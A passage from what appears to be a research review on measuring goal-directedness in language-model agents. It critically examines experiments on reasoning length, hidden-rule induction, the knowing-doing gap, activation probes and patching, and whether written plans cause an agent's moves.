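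The two groups differ in training and reasoning length, but also in size, age and many other ways. When Kolasani and colleagues varied only a model's reasoning effort, its score improved by up to 20%. Changing the harness had a similar effect. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3 when it had to request the board and the legal moves, and 96.7 when the prompt supplied them, on a scale where a draw counts as half a win. The figures of 71.9% and 24.4% therefore partly measure how well each group performs with this harness.

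### Reasoning models and hidden rules

Reasoning models don't always do better. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, showed models short records of play from chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack. Each game had some normal rules and some unusual hidden ones. In chess, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models had to work out the rules from the records, without playing. The chess records contained 10 to 12 moves.

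The non-reasoning models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2. The reasoning models were o3, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini. Most models identified over 90% of the normal rules. On one hidden chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, and the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. The differences were similar in the other games.

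Jin and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up as a model reasons. If $e_k$ is the error in its belief after step $k$, then

$$e_k=(1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1}-\gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is how well the step addresses what is wrong, $\gamma_k$ is how far the model changes its belief in response, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. They conclude that there is an optimal length, beyond which more reasoning increases the expected error. But this doesn't follow if all the steps are alike. With constant $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

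$$E_k=(1-\gamma\alpha)^2E_{k-1}+\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

which either falls at every step or rises at every step. For it to fall and then rise, something has to change along the way, for instance if later steps are noisier.

The researchers also read reasoning that had led to wrong answers. The most common error was using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. It made up 40% to 61% of errors, depending on the game and model. The mistake is understandable because several of the hidden rules did involve numbers, including one that made a dice roll win if its total was prime.

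The reasoning models had initially done worse than the non-reasoning ones, but they did better in most games when given a template for breaking down the problem, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a 1,000-token limit on their reasoning. Their weights stayed the same, so the initial deficit can't be a fixed effect of reinforcement learning. However, the comparison favors the reasoning models because the non-reasoning models did not get the same help.

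As in LLM CHESS, the main comparison varies training and reasoning length together, across models that also differ in other ways. The scoring is also a problem because GPT-4o, one of the models tested, judged whether each model's rule matched the real one. It may have been more likely to accept wording like its own.

These models are also old. Learn2Play Bench includes newer ones but doesn't compare any model with a non-reasoning version of itself, so it can't show whether reasoning still hurts performance.

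The models only described rules, so these results are not evidence about what they pursue. But in a perturbation test, a reasoning model that is worse at working out an unannounced change could seem to pursue its goal less.

### Changing the goal after training

All of these experiments either keep the goal the same or don't ask the model to act on one. To test whether reinforcement learning affects what a model pursues, the tester would have to change the goal. Suppose one copy of a model learns by reinforcement to leave mazes through a red door, and another learns by imitating successful runs to the same door. The prompt names the red door throughout training. The tester then puts both copies in new mazes, with a red door and a blue door equally far away, and names the blue door in the prompt.

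The important measure is which door each copy heads for, not how quickly it gets there. Suppose both copies reach the blue door 95% of the time when it is the only one. With both doors present, the imitating copy heads for the blue door in 60% of mazes and the reinforcement-trained copy in 90%. Inability to reach the blue door could not explain that difference. But the imitating copy might have stopped using the part of the prompt that names the door, just as Lin and colleagues' model stopped using the names of the moves. Training more copies with the named door varied from maze to maze would test that.

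Reinforcement learning could also make a model pursue an outcome more persistently, but not the outcome in the prompt. For example, the reinforcement-trained copy might keep choosing the red door and follow it when the tester moves it. Its score for reaching the blue door would then be low, and a tester who looked only at that score would conclude that the training had made it less goal-directed.

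## Do stated plans and internal states match behaviour after a change?

In the two-door test, a tester who sees only the moves has to guess why the agent chose a door. A language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, so the tester can also check which door it planned to reach. Researchers can also use probes to read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. Probes work on game-trained networks too, but the Atari and CoinRun agents could not state a plan in words.

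### Four outcomes after a change

Suppose an agent usually takes the left corridor to an exit, and a tester blocks that corridor but leaves a longer route on the right. The agent's plan and its moves can each change or stay the same.

| | The moves change | The moves stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan changes** | The agent writes that it should go right, and does. This fits pursuit of the exit, but the plan may have played no part in the choice. | The agent writes that it should go right, then walks into the new wall. It may be unable to carry out its plan, or a habit may override it. |
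| **The plan stays the same** | The agent writes that it will go left, then goes right. Something other than the written plan guides its moves. | The agent writes that it will go left and walks into the new wall. It may have missed the wall or be recalling the old route. |

If an agent's stated plan and moves both change after the maze changes, this is weak evidence of goal pursuit unless both fit the new maze. An agent that produced random plans and moves would also change both.

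### Moving one piece on a chessboard

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) shifted a king or a pawn in 25 endgame puzzles and compared the moves and explanations that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave before and after. The model's move changed in 96% of the altered positions. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because shifting a piece can make the old move impossible, and a model that played at random would also change its move nearly every time. Parfenova does not report how often the move differed between runs on an unchanged board.

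The explanations followed the changes only loosely. The old and new explanations had an average similarity of 0.20, where 1 means identical text, so most of the wording changed but some stock phrases survived. Parfenova also had a language model guess the chosen move from the position and the explanation, and its guess changed in 82% of cases. But the guesser saw the new position too, so its guess could have changed even if the explanation had not. It would be most useful to know whether the explanation still pointed to the chosen move after the change, but the experiment can't show this because the guesser rarely identified the right move even before the change.

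A larger experiment in the same paper suggests why. Parfenova removed every explicit mention of a move from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations of its moves. On 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B guessed the chosen move 4.7% of the time from the position alone, 7.3% with the edited explanation and 68.0% with the full one. The explanations mostly revealed the move by naming it. GPT-4.1-mini did much better at guessing its own moves from edited explanations, at 38% to 40% on about 200 puzzles, but Parfenova did not test it with the position alone, and it may have just chosen the same moves again.

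### Right calculation, wrong button

Researchers call a mismatch between what a model works out and what it then does the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues measured it in Gemma2 27B with their button game. They told the model to follow a standard strategy, UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each button $i$ a value and presses the button with the highest one. In the version the model wrote down, the value is

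$$\mathrm{UCB}_i=\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_i$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the number of steps. A button that nobody has pressed has an infinite value, so the strategy tries every button once before it returns to any of them.

Schmied and colleagues had the model play 64 games of 50 steps. Its calculations ranked the right button first in 87% of steps. In those steps, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, perhaps because the two figures use different denominators, but the gap between the model's calculations and its actions is large either way.

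The paper's example complicates this result. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and all the others infinity, but then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green. The mistake came between the calculation and the conclusion, so a tester who compared only the stated choice with the button pressed would have missed it.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct calculated correctly in only 13.7% of steps and pressed the right button in 41.6% of those. For a model trained to read research papers, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Pressing at random would be right a third of the time, so a correct calculation did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct much.

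*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gap as a failure of execution, where a model can write a correct algorithm but can't carry it out. The gap would then be a capability confound and provide little evidence about goals. Gemma's mistake could fit this account, since the model failed to treat infinity as the largest value. But Gemma also pressed the button with the best rewards so far, as an agent drawn to known rewards would. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the model the finished list of values, without any rewards, and asking for the largest.

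Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer mismatch in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues used, in a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction, yet it had chosen to move that way. However, the researchers asked the question in a separate run, so the model may not have worked out the answer when it chose its move. They also picked these cases from a set of failures, so we can't tell from them how common this mismatch is.

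### A blurred map inside the model

A bad move may be a sensible attempt to reach the goal if the agent has a wrong picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. The probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Its predictions for all the squares formed a map.

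The maps were right for about 70% of squares overall, and for 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was right for only 39.1% of squares on those grids. The maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked several squares around them. The most likely square for each was on average less than two squares from the true one, even in the largest grids.

The paper doesn't compare the overall accuracy with a simple baseline. In an open 11×11 room with a wall around the edge, a map that marked every square as open would be 65% correct. The rough positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence, because a probe can't learn them from the usual shape of a grid.

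When Arghal and colleagues read the last three tokens of the reasoning instead, the maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout towards the next move. Okcu and colleagues found a similar decline. Their probe's best guess for the agent's position was within one square of the truth in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after. The grid is still in the model's input, and the model can draw on it again through tokens that the probe doesn't read, so these declines don't mean that the model has lost the information about the maze.

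### Were the wrong moves right on the decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues used the maps to reinterpret the agent's mistakes. If $a$ is the agent's move, and $B_{\text{real}}$ and $B_{\text{map}}$ are the sets of best moves in the real grid and on the decoded map, their recovery rate is

$$\text{recovery}=P(a\in B_{\text{map}}\mid a\notin B_{\text{real}})$$

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. The paper attributes a substantial fraction of the failures to inaccurate internal maps rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

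Some wrong moves would match the decoded map by luck, and the paper gives no chance level. The two equally good moves that open space often allows might suggest a level of 50%, but recovery counts only moves that are wrong in the real grid. For an agent that chose at random among those, the chance level would be

$$\text{chance}=\frac{|B_{\text{map}}\setminus B_{\text{real}}|}{4-|B_{\text{real}}|}$$

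Suppose the goal is above the agent and to its right, so the best moves are up and right. If the decoded map puts the goal above and to the left, its best moves are up and left. Left is then one of the two wrong moves but a best move on the decoded map, so a wrong move chosen at random would match the map 50% of the time by chance. If the map puts the goal in the correct direction, neither wrong move matches it, and chance is zero. In a loop-free maze, three moves are wrong at each square, so if the decoded map also has a single best move, chance is at most 33%.

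| Wall density | Moves wrong in the real grid | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (loop-free maze) | 33.4% | 37.4% |

In the sparser grids, recovery is well above what luck would plausibly produce, although the agent made few mistakes there. In the loop-free mazes, where it made the most mistakes, recovery is barely above the 33% expected by chance, and the chance rate could be higher if the blurred map offers more than one best move. So inaccurate maps are a good explanation for mistakes in sparse grids but a weak one in mazes. The researchers could test this by replacing each wrong move with another wrong move chosen at random and recomputing recovery on the same maps.

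The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded maps (about 87% versus 82.5% on average). When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted better than the real grid. Part of that improvement is automatic, because allowing more positions means more moves count as right.

Okcu and colleagues handle the uncertainty differently. They weight every possible situation $s$ by the probability $q(s)$ that their probes give it, and measure how much value the agent's move $a$ loses compared with the best single move:

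$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(s,a)]$$

Here $g(s,a)$ is an estimate of how much the agent values where a move leads. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned, even though the probes decoded the situation with less certainty after reasoning. The agent's moves thus fitted its decoded beliefs better after it reasoned. But $R$ is a rough measure, because the researchers estimated $g$ from the agent's own choices, and the estimate predicted only 29.2% of new choices without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning.

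### Reading information and using it

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from three tokens. It predicts all ten at once, so it can't base later predictions on earlier ones. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the agent reasoned, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

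Random guessing is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. A decoder that had information about only the rough direction of the goal could beat it by predicting several moves in that direction. The result is therefore modest evidence that the model represents a plan several moves long.

Testing whether such information affects behaviour requires changing it. Arghal and colleagues did this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They used pairs of 7×7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so the best move differed. The agent had moved correctly in both grids of each pair. Copying a single layer, one of the network's processing stages, never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, either at the tokens for the grid or at those just before the action. In a control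 where both grids had the same best move, patching left the agent's move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so it did not simply disrupt the model.

The model may still use the goal's position despite the single-layer result, because later layers can fetch that information again from other tokens. We also learn little from the success with all layers, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid.

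A probe can extract information that the model itself never uses. Okcu and colleagues trained probes, which are simple models, on the activations of an agent in a grid with four rooms. A probe trained to predict the best move was right 96.0% of the time, but one trained to predict the agent's actual move was right only 45.4% of the time. The activations contained enough information to work out a good move, but the probe may have worked it out instead of the agent.

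### Does the text guide the moves?

When an agent's plan and moves both adapt to a change, an internal representation of the goal may produce both. The written plan may instead cause the moves. The plan could also be an account that plays no part in how the model chooses its moves.

Okcu and colleagues have fairly strong evidence that text can cause a model's moves. They took the prompt from one decision and added reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model then assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the added reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. However, the added text could also have given the model wrong information about its position, so this doesn't show that a plan changed the move.

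A second experiment inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. But the inserted sentence named the answer, so the model may just have been following a suggestion.

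Parfenova found that even irrelevant text can affect how a model ranks chess moves. Qwen2.5-32B ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of puzzles when given only the position, and in 26% when also given a short explanation from another puzzle. Qwen didn't write these explanations, so the result doesn't show that a model's own explanation guides its choice.

Other results fit the view that the written reasoning partly describes a choice the model has already made. Okcu and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. In 753 decisions where they could identify a written commitment to the move, the preference had almost always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. The second half of the reasoning may therefore have little effect on many decisions. The first half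 could still have caused the choice, and in 63% of decisions the model had already mentioned a possible move before its preference settled.

Parfenova describes the chess explanations as post hoc, meaning that they justify a choice already made. They therefore can't have caused the moves, as reasoning written beforehand could have.

### An intervention that would separate them

To distinguish the three accounts, a tester has to change the goal separately in the text and in the activations. Suppose an agent is prompted to leave through the blue door and writes a plan that names that door. In one run, the tester replaces "blue" with "red" in the plan without suggesting any move. In another, the tester leaves the existing text alone and changes the activations that represent the target door.

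| Account | Red door in the written plan | Red door in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| A represented goal produces both plan and moves | The agent still heads for the blue door, and may correct the plan | Later plans and moves both switch to the red door |
| The text causes the moves | The agent heads for the red door | The moves switch only if the later text does |
| The text is a story told alongside | The agent still heads for the blue door | The plan and the moves do not reliably switch together |

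Testers can already edit the text, but editing the activations is harder because nobody has shown how to change only the target in this model. Okcu and colleagues tried to steer it towards a particular move by adding a direction to its activations. This worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. Replacing the activations of the most recent reasoning tokens, up to 12 of them, redirected the move in at most 20.8% of cases.

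The text edit is more informative when combined with a perturbation. If the agent heads for the red door after the edit, the tester can block its route with a wall and leave the edited plan in its input. An agent that has taken the red door as its target should find another way there, while one that only followed a direction suggested by the text will get stuck at the wall.
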